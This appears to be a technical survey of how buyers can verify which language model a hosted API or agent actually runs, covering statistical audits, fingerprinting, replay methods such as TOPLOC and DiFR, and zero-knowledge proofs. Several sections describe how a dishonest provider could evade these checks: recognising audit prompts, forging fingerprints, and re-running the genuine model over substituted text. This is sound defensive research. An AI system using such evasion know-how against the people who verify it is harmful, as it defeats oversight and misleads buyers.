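The MMD test did badly when Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from quantized copies. When the copies supplied 20 per cent of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5 per cent of the time, which is how often it flags an honest provider. The rate is this low because the MMD is a squared distance. If a share s of the answers comes from the copy, the MMD is s² of its value under full substitution, or one twenty-fifth at 20 per cent. For smaller models the test's power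 stayed below 20 per cent even when every answer came from the copy. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding that the test is strong against all but the mildest compression, and it suggests that the power of such tests depends a good deal on the set-up.

An API gives buyers a much stronger signal when it returns the probability the model gave each token. These probabilities are very sensitive to the weights, so a buyer with a reference copy can compare them directly and detect even a quantized model. However, Cai and colleagues also saw small differences between software versions and between two types of graphics processor. For the same reason, checks that recompute an output need some tolerance. Even with the random choice of tokens turned off, none of the 100 answers they requested from commercial services exactly matched their own copy's. The provider also decides whether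 to return probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers they surveyed returned none, and most of the others returned only a handful per token. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and pointed to attested hardware instead.

### Resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to certain regions, including China, so intermediaries sell access to customers there. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services *shadow APIs* in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who disclose no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17.

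Between September and December 2025 the researchers tested eight models at three of the services, 24 endpoints in all. Their main tool was LLMmap, a *fingerprinting* program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. At one service, answers sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two services sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but appeared to supply its ordinary chat model.

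To measure the method's error rate, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, half of them dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7 per cent and missed 18.7 per cent. At LLMmap's 3 per cent rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven failures.

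Some of the individual matches are doubtful, though. In two cases LLMmap identified a larger sibling of the advertised model, but a provider trying to save money would more likely substitute a smaller one. In two others it identified endpoints advertised as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Either the fingerprint was wrong or the service was using more than one model. Zhang and colleagues describe a match as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof.

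Across the endpoints, the researchers found no relation between price and loss of accuracy. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini-2.0-flash, but the fingerprint pointed to a different Gemini model. Some other resellers now display badges saying that their models have passed verification, a claim buyers have no way to check.

### Genuine weights, faulty service

Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint at all three services in the study, but its accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam was about 37 per cent at each of them, compared with 84 per cent at Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short. If so, buyers got the advertised weights but not the advertised product. A claim about which hosted model is running has to cover the settings and surrounding software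 as well as the weights.

Developers can make mistakes when serving their own models on their own machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models between August and early September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one fault sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system pick worse output too often. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* repeats Anthropic's figure that the routing fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

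*Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (InfoQ, 2025) reports that users complained from early August, but the problem at first looked like normal variation. One of the faults lasted about a month, according to dates quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025). Some users suspected that the company was deliberately saving money. Willison also quotes its denial: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." That may well be true, but outsiders could not check it, because Claude's weights are secret and Anthropic was one of the four providers in Cai and colleagues' survey that returned no token probabilities. Users could tell that something had changed, but they had to rely on the company's account of the cause.

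Open weights make comparison easier. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, and many vendors host the model in competition with Moonshot's own service. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* publicly compares these vendors, concentrating on *tool calls*, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to search a database. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version for a general testing package, sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts and checks whether the model calls tools in the same cases as on Moonshot's service and whether the calls are in the right format.

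In the 15 November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's regular service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster "Turbo" version made 1,984. On the same prompts, the vendor Fireworks made 1,703 (13 per cent fewer than Moonshot's regular service), although all were in the correct format. A vendor can produce such a gap without swapping the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of a popular program for running models, traces similar failures to outdated *chat templates*, the formatting that wraps a user's messages before the model reads them. Moonshot seems to take a similar view. In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it promises vendors early access to new models so that they can find faults before users do, and says it will keep a public leaderboard. However, Moonshot is judging its competitors against its own service.

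### Allowing for honest differences

If the null hypothesis requires the served distribution to equal the reference exactly, a test will flag honest providers whose settings differ from the buyer's. The buyer can raise the threshold until those providers pass, but dishonest ones may then pass too.

In *API-TAIL* (October 2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues measured how serious this is. They replaced the single null hypothesis with a composite one, under which a provider is honest if *some* legitimate configuration of the advertised model could have produced its answers. Their list has 16 to 19 configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts, precisions and penalties for repeating words. When the thresholds were loose enough to accept every configuration on the list, neither the MMD test nor a more recent test based on ranks detected any of the cases in which a provider substituted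 10 per cent of 200 answers.

Their own method starts from the observation that an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that stand out. It needs the weights of the advertised model but only one answer per prompt. The auditor runs each returned answer through the model to see how surprising each token was, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. For an answer with L tokens the score is

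z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), summed over t = 1, …, L,

where sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer that the model itself wrote will usually have a z near zero. All three quantities depend on the temperature, which the auditor does not know, so the auditor picks the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than any configuration on the list would normally produce. In the experiments that limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

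Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 ordinary commercial endpoints that they classed as honest, for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9 per cent. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models into genuine ones. With 10 per cent substitution and 200 requests, power was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and answer length. The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where it fails:

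| Substitute for 10% of answers | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

In the last case, with long answers, the test's power never rose above 7 per cent, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. A company that quietly keeps serving last year's version would probably go undetected. Heavily compressed copies also passed on short answers. The composite null also depends on the list used to build it. Removing the repetition penalties from that list raised false alarms on short answers from the Qwen developer's own endpoint to 27 per cent. A provider that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79 per cent of the time on short answers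 and 99 per cent on long ones, although it was serving the advertised model.

### When the provider recognises the test

None of these experiments included a provider that treats auditors differently from other customers, but Cai and colleagues describe how one could. The provider compares each prompt with known test questions, sends any matches to the genuine model, and answers everything else with the cheaper one. It can also substitute less often when the pattern of requests looks like an audit. In program-game terms, the provider can deviate undetected on every request that it knows is not a test.

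Many of the tests described so far are easy for a vendor to recognise. Moonshot's verifier uses a published set of prompts, LLMmap always sends the same kind of odd question, and the MMD test sends each prompt ten times. A vendor could therefore get a perfect score on Moonshot's leaderboard by keeping a genuine copy of the model just for the leaderboard and serving customers a different one.

An auditor can respond by making the test look like ordinary traffic. The rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, which Mei and colleagues used for comparison, sends each natural-looking prompt only once. The auditor generates 100 answers to that prompt with a local copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them by a score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. API-TAIL takes its prompts from real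 conversations, coding and mathematics. Because it needs only one answer per prompt, a buyer could even apply it to answers received in normal use, which would leave no separate test requests for the provider to detect.

This prevents one way of cheating but not others. Both tests need the model's weights, so auditors cannot use them on closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. A provider may also recognise an auditor by account or payment details, even if the requests don't identify the auditor. It can also imitate the advertised model. Mei and colleagues cite a 2026 study which shows that providers can forge fingerprints.

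If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers, at least indirectly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses the short reasoning summaries many models now display next to an answer. Before the service starts, a trusted auditor secretly assigns each model its own set of favoured tokens, about 30 per cent of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model use them more often in its summaries. Later the auditor counts the favoured tokens in a summary. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of honest summaries, the method caught at least 97.5 per cent of substitutions on average in each of three subject areas, and 87 per cent for the hardest pair of models. The models tested were small, with at most seven billion parameters.

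The add-on affects only the summary. The researchers acknowledge that a provider could pass the check by having the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. A forger can also train an imitation on published summaries, and in the worst case 63 per cent of the forged summaries passed. A provider could also try to hide a summary's origin by translating it into another language and back. When the researchers tried a bilingual rewrite, detection fell to 79 per cent on average.

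A provider that substitutes another model to save money has to do so often, because its savings grow with the share of requests it diverts. Frequent substitution is also easier for a test like API-TAIL to detect, so statistical audits can keep this kind of cheating small, at least for open-weight models and dissimilar substitutes. Leeds, however, is worried about a single answer. York's agent might answer honestly all week, with a different model taking over only for the message that cancels Friday's order. A test that counts unusual answers in a batch won't detect one substitution among hundreds of answers, so Leeds would need evidence about that particular answer.

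## Replaying a model's output on its published weights

If York's agent uses an open-weight model, Leeds can check a particular answer by running the same weights on the same input and comparing the results. Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time and must reread its weights from memory for each one, but it can process existing text in a single pass, computing what it would have written at each position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says that this pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing does.

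Leeds can't demand an exact match, because honest providers would often fail to produce one. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave Qwen-3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token.

### Why identical runs differ

Language models do their arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that adding the same eight numbers in different orders can produce 102 different totals.

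Running a model twice with the same input and settings can give different outputs, mainly because the server's load varies. A server processes requests in batches, and its software splits up long sums differently for large and small batches, so an answer can depend on how many other customers are online. Many engineers instead blame parallel hardware, on the theory that a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its cores happen to finish. Thinking Machines Lab found that this doesn't happen when a language model runs. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last bit.

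*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that responses also change with the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain of thought.

In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab released *batch-invariant* versions of the operations that add up long rows of numbers, which keep the same order of addition whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, added them. In tests with 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the new mode always produced one. Requests took 34 per cent longer on average; LMSYS quotes a 61.5 per cent slowdown for the original version. LMSYS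 recommended the mode mainly for debugging. At its release it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or models spread over more than two processors.

With this software, a verifier can require an exact match if it has the same chips and software version as the provider. Providers use many kinds of chip and often write their own software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers to still need tests that tolerate small differences.

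### TOPLOC

While a model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the final set of these is the last *hidden state*. Hidden states contain much more information about the weights than the text does, but they are bulky. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the last hidden state takes up 8,192 bytes per token. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to about 8 bytes per token:

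1. While generating the answer, the provider takes the last hidden state once every 32 tokens and picks out its 128 largest values, because rounding disturbs large values least.
2. The provider encodes these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes, and sends it with the answer.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in one pass and finds the 128 largest values in its own hidden state.
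4. The verifier compares each value with the one the polynomial gives for that position. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ in scale (the floating-point exponent), or if the remaining digits differ too much.

Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches in scale across several types of graphics processor and software variants, while runs where the provider used a different model had at least 125. The method also detected hidden system prompts, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos, which caused at least 67 mismatches. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They chose the thresholds partly by looking at these same honest runs, but the gap between 28 and 125 is wide enough that this hardly affects the result for swapped models.

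Matching hardware matters more for compressed models. Ong and colleagues say that the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic is small, and that telling the two apart may require the same hardware. Karvonen and colleagues judge that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails to detect quantization.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the use of TOPLOC in training a reasoning model on text generated by computers that the organisers did not control. Validators checked TOPLOC fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated the text. The organisers rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones.

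A dishonest provider can still beat the method, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge. It has a cheaper model write the answer, runs the advertised model over the finished text once, just as the verifier will, and sends the resulting fingerprints. These are genuine even though the advertised model did not write the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that all fingerprints of internal values have this weakness, because they show only that the model could process the text. The provider still has to run the large model, but a single pass over finished text takes relatively little compute, which is also why verification is practical.

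### SVIP

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, designed a test for users who cannot run the large model at all. A trusted platform, such as a marketplace for computing power, runs it in advance and trains several small networks on its hidden states. The platform gives the user a secret string of 48 bits and gives the provider only an encoded version of it. The check then works as follows:

1. The provider runs the model on the prompt, feeds the hidden states and the encoded secret into one of the small networks, and returns the output, a list of 1,024 numbers.
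2. The user runs a second small network on this list to predict a label.
3. The user computes the correct label from the prompt and the secret, using a third network.
4. The user accepts if the two labels are close enough.

Because the platform trained the networks only on the advertised model's hidden states, other models' hidden states usually lead to the wrong label. The list takes up about 4 kilobytes per prompt, however long the answer is. Ong and colleagues' comparison lists SVIP at 20 kilobytes per token, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The user's part takes less than a hundredth of a second.

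Sun and colleagues tested five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters against six substitutes of at most about 7 billion. The test wrongly flagged 3.0 to 4.4 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model, and accepted at most 2.4 per cent of substitutions. A quantized copy of the advertised model would be harder to detect than these much smaller models.

Without the secret, a provider could work out the correct label and build a matching list without running any language model, an attack that succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. A provider can also train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states look like the large model's. For Llama-2-13B, this attack worked less than half the time with up to 400 sample prompts collected under one secret, so the platform has to replace each secret after a few hundred prompts. SVIP also has a version of TOPLOC's weakness. The hidden states come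 from the prompt, so a provider could run the advertised model on the prompt alone and have a cheaper one write the answer.

### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues closed this gap by also checking how the model chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a *logit*. In the sampling method they studied, the software adds a random number to each logit, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a *seed*, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses this as follows:

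1. The customer and provider agree on a seed, and the provider generates the answer with it.
2. The provider returns the answer and nothing else, so there is no extra data to store.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and answer through the model in one pass, adds the same random numbers to its logits and finds the token it would have picked at each position.
4. The verifier scores each token by how far its total falls short of the highest:

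δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c]),

where v is the verifier's token, c is the provider's, ℓ is the logit, g is the random number and T is the temperature. If the tokens match, δ is zero. The verifier caps very large values, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those of honest runs.

Suppose the two highest totals at one position are 7.31 for "order" and 7.29 for "buy". If York's message has "buy" there, δ is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it has "cancel", which has a total of 4.10, δ is 3.21, which rounding almost certainly cannot explain.

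In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR separated models with 4-bit weights from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Detecting compression of only the model's stored record of earlier tokens usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, because a slightly altered model often still picks the same token more than 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers pooled honest runs from different graphics processors, the basic score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the three models they tested.

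A second method, Activation-DiFR, shrinks hidden states by multiplying them by a random matrix that both sides know. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. To detect the subtler compression with an AUC of 0.999, it needed about 0.3 bytes per token on matching hardware, half as much as TOPLOC. When the provider and verifier had different processors, it needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. Like TOPLOC, it does not check what generated the text.

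Token-DiFR works only if customers can set the seed and know the provider's sampling procedure. If York could choose the seed after seeing the results, it could try seeds until the genuine model produced the message it wanted. Customers can already test providers of open-weight models with temperature-zero requests, which need no seed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could run the genuine model only for these requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

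### Replaying commercial agents

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) applies replay to agents that use tools and pass work to one another, many of them built on commercial models. The verifier reruns the recorded input and compares the new output with the recorded one, character by character. In a study of nine models from seven providers, repeated answers had an average similarity of 0.987 for Haiku 4.5 but only 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, on a scale where 1 means identical.

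Code was much more repeatable than prose. Zhou suggests a pass mark of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose, but he reports an average similarity of 0.114 between different providers' answers, which would pass the prose test. He recommends combining four measures of similarity instead of relying on one. If only the provider can run the model, the provider must also run the replay, and it could use the same substitute model both times.

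Zhou adds that if one agent in a chain produces output that is impossible to verify, replaying the agents after it shows only that they correctly processed an input of unknown origin.

### How many answers to check

Even a cheap replay adds up over millions of answers, so verifiers usually check a random sample. If a provider substitutes a share p of its answers, n independent random checks all miss the substitutions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To catch at least one with 95 per cent probability, the verifier needs

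n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The verifier needs 59 checks if the provider substitutes 5 per cent of its answers, and 2,995 if the provider substitutes 0.1 per cent. These figures assume that the verifier recognises every substitution it checks. If it recognises only half, the first figure rises to 119.

Zhou uses the same formula when all n checks pass. The share of substituted answers is then at most 1 − α^(1/n), with confidence 1 − α. After fifty passed checks, we can be 99 per cent confident that no more than 8.9 per cent of answers would fail.

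Sampling works well against a provider that cheats often to save money. If a verifier checks 1 per cent of answers at random, a provider that substitutes 1,000 of them has about one chance in 23,000 of escaping every check, but a provider that substitutes only one has a 99 per cent chance. To deter that single substitution, the penalty must be at least 99 times what the provider gains by getting away with it, or the provider still gains on average. Such a penalty is feasible when each substitution saves a fraction of a cent, but much harder when one message decides a large contract.

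Checking every answer would not fully solve the problem, because evidence from one answer can be weak. SVIP flags about one honest answer in thirty, so a single flag is not strong evidence of cheating. Sun and colleagues show that averaging over 30 prompts makes errors very rare, but this helps only if the provider cheats on many of those prompts. Token-DiFR also works best on long texts, and a message cancelling an order may be only 20 tokens long. A very different model might still be detectable from such a short message, but a compressed or lightly retrained one could easily go undetected.

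Leeds could refuse to act on any message from York until it has replayed that message. But York's agent can cancel the order by writing to the manufacturer. Leeds would learn of that message only afterwards, if at all, and replaying it would not restore the discount.

### Where replay does not reach

Replaying a model's output requires its weights. Karvonen and colleagues note that a company with a closed model can use their methods to check its own servers, but its customers cannot. The company could give the weights to an auditor, but the customers would then have to trust the auditor. Zero-knowledge proofs are an attempt to let customers verify an output without rerunning the model or seeing its weights.

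The verifier also needs the full input, including any system prompt, documents and results from tools. A provider that keeps its system prompt secret may fail a replay even though it is running the right model. A worse problem is that York could search for an input that makes the genuine model produce a cancellation, then give Leeds a false record showing that its agent received that input. The replay would then match. Zhou proposes that the sender of each input sign a fingerprint of it, so that the recipient cannot alter the record later. This works for messages from Leeds or the manufacturer, but not for a stock level that York's agent reads from York's own database, because York is the sender.

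Even a perfect replay covers only an answer that someone has declared. It supports the identity claim for that answer, but does not show which program will run on Friday. It is also weak evidence that nothing else is running. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that anyone with a copy of the weights can run many instances at once. York could submit every answer from one instance for replay while another instance, or a different model, worked on something York never disclosed.

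## Zero-knowledge proofs that an output came from a given model

Suppose York has trained its own ordering model and keeps the weights secret, so Leeds cannot replay it. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, York could still show that this model produced a particular message, and Leeds could check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scheme. Let θ be the weights, x the input and f the model, so the output is y = f(θ, x).

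1. York publishes a cryptographic commitment to θ, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. York runs the model on x and gets y.
3. York computes a proof that the weights fixed in step 1, applied to x, give y.
4. Leeds checks the proof against the published value, x and y.

Many systems build the published value from a tree of hashes. York cuts an encoded copy of the weights into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. To show later that a piece belongs to the encoded copy, York sends the piece and one neighbouring hash per level, which is 30 hashes for a billion pieces. York can also mix in random numbers so that the pieces it opens reveal nothing about the weights.

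A proof system is *sound* if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) defines a proof as *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. A system can have one property without the other. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a false claim passes any one round of checking with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰³, but the proofs contain values computed from the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so he recommends Sable only for open-weight models.

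### Checking a product with random numbers

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without redoing it. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],

and suppose York claims that AB = C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. Leeds picks a test vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which are equal if the claim is true.

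With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so Leeds finds the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and Leeds misses the error because the zero removes the column of C that contains it.

In this example the two sides differ by r₂, the second entry of r, so only r₂ = 0 hides the error. Leeds should therefore draw the entries at random from a very large set. Proof systems use a *finite field*, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Any result of p or more is replaced by its remainder after division by p. In Sable p is 2,130,706,433, so one random vector over that field would miss the error about once in two billion tries. The chance of missing an error is at most 1/p for any wrong product of any size, because if a row of C is wrong somewhere, then for any choice of the other entries of r, only one value of the entry at the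 wrong position makes the errors cancel.

Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. Checking the product with Freivalds' algorithm takes about 50 million, because it requires only three multiplications of a matrix by a vector.

York must not know r before it states C, or it could choose errors that a check using r would not detect. Leeds could send r afterwards, but most systems avoid this exchange by computing the random numbers from a hash of everything the prover has already fixed. York can then make a small change and try again as often as it likes, so a one in two billion chance of missing an error is too high. Sable draws its random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

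### Sum-check

Leeds would need both matrices to use Freivalds' check, but one of them holds York's secret weights. The *sum-check* protocol, published in 1992, reduces the claim about the whole product to a claim about a single value from each matrix.

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a formula that gives the right entry for each row and column:

- A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k
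- B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j
- C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 5ij, York's false claim (the true product has 4ij at the end)

The formulas also accept numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol relies on this. The numbers below are small for readability.

1. Leeds picks a random point, say i = 2 and j = 3. York's formula for C gives 106 there, so York is now claiming that A(2, 0)·B(0, 3) + A(2, 1)·B(1, 3) = 106. The true sum is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.
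2. York sends a polynomial g(k) that is supposed to equal A(2, k)·B(k, 3), and Leeds checks that g(0) + g(1) = 106. The honest polynomial, 40 + 18k + 2k², would give 100. York has to send a false one, such as 43 + 18k + 2k².
3. Leeds picks a random k, say 7. York's polynomial gives 267, but A(2, 7)·B(7, 3) = 12 × 22 = 264, so Leeds rejects the claim.

Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false g passes step 3 with probability at most 2/p. Larger matrices need more rounds, one for each binary digit of k, so a width of 4,096 takes twelve.

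Leeds needed only the values 12 and 22 from the two matrices. If B holds the weights, York proves that 22 is consistent with the cryptographic commitment. A holds the output of the previous layer, so the next sum-check tests the claimed value 12. The check works backwards through the model from the answer to the prompt. To make the procedure zero-knowledge, *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) has the prover send the polynomials and values only as cryptographic commitments, with a further proof that the hidden numbers pass the verifier's checks.

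Benno and colleagues quote an estimate that a proof protocol designed for matrix products adds a fraction of a per cent to the work of multiplying, while a general-purpose one can make the multiplication many times slower. According to Allen and colleagues, much of the computation needed for a proof comes from the model's other functions and from the way the proof system represents numbers.

### Lookup tables and whole numbers

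Softmax, one of these other functions, turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Computing eˣ with only additions and multiplications would take many steps, so provers use a public table of inputs and outputs and prove that every pair they used appears in it.

Each extra bit of input doubles the length of the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, and one for 32-bit inputs would have more than four billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard solution of splitting each input into pieces of perhaps 5 to 12 bits, with a small table for each piece. This works well for exponentials because e raised to a sum equals the product of e raised to each term.

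The field contains only whole numbers, so the prover has to scale and round the model's floating-point numbers. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.734 becomes 73. The field also replaces any result of p or more with its remainder after division by p. If p were 7, the product 3 × 4 = 12 would count as 5, and York could pass off a wrong result as correct. Solberg calculates that the total inside a softmax over a million tokens can reach about half of Sable's p, so Sable also has to prove that no calculation exceeds its limits.

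### What the proofs cost

Benno and colleagues estimate that general-purpose proof systems take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as long as running the program. Specialised systems are much faster. zkLLM, published in 2024, proved outputs of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and its developers reported that a proof for the largest took 803 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran a later public version on a different graphics card and estimated that a proof for a 32-layer model would take about 25 minutes.

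Several systems followed in 2025 and 2026. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT* for models the size of GPT-2 (about 125 million parameters), and Solberg gives its proving time as about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Jolt Atlas has also been tested on models up to that size. DeepProve's developers report 64 tokens a minute on a 24-core server, and slowdowns of 24 to 1,000 times compared with plain inference. The company Polyhedra (2025) claims that its zkPyTorch software takes 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 on a single processor core. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the preprint behind this figure describes no experimental set-up and has not passed peer review.

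In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves that an output came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token. The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM and Sable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). FlashProve's proving time comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different scheme, and its proof size and checking time come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

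| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 59 s for a 1,024-token request | 19 MB | 17 to 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s |

FlashProve is faster when it handles 24 requests together, reaching about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor. That figure counts every token the model reads. In the main benchmark, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens but checks only the token that follows. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to speed, although that mode uses a looser test.

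Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per graphics processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load. These ratios are not directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is the time an ordinary server takes to read a prompt, which is quicker per token than writing a reply. Both systems still greatly improve on an earlier one, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model, according to an Anthropic figure repeated in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

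FlashProve takes 39 minutes to compute the cryptographic commitment. The commitment hides the weights for only about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. The system handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with models that use only part of their weights for each token, such as Llama 4 Maverick. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

An overhead of 40 to 90 times is too much for most everyday traffic, and attested hardware adds far less overhead. But York doesn't need to prove everything its agent writes. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for an order of 500 infusion pumps.

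### The model in the proof and the model on the server

FlashProve and Sable both prove that an output came from a rounded version of the model that works in whole numbers. This version may answer a particular question differently from the original, even if it scores about as well on tests overall. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

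A provider can serve customers the integer model itself, as Solberg recommends, so that the proof applies to the output they receive. Serving the ordinary model and proving its answers afterwards is harder. FlashProve's researchers compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point server with the integer model's top choices, and according to Ticong, no reply matched at every position. That is consistent with a test in which FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit model on 6.8 per cent of tokens. If disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

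The looser test accepts some tokens that were not the integer model's first choice. More honest replies pass as a result, but a reply from a similar model may pass too.

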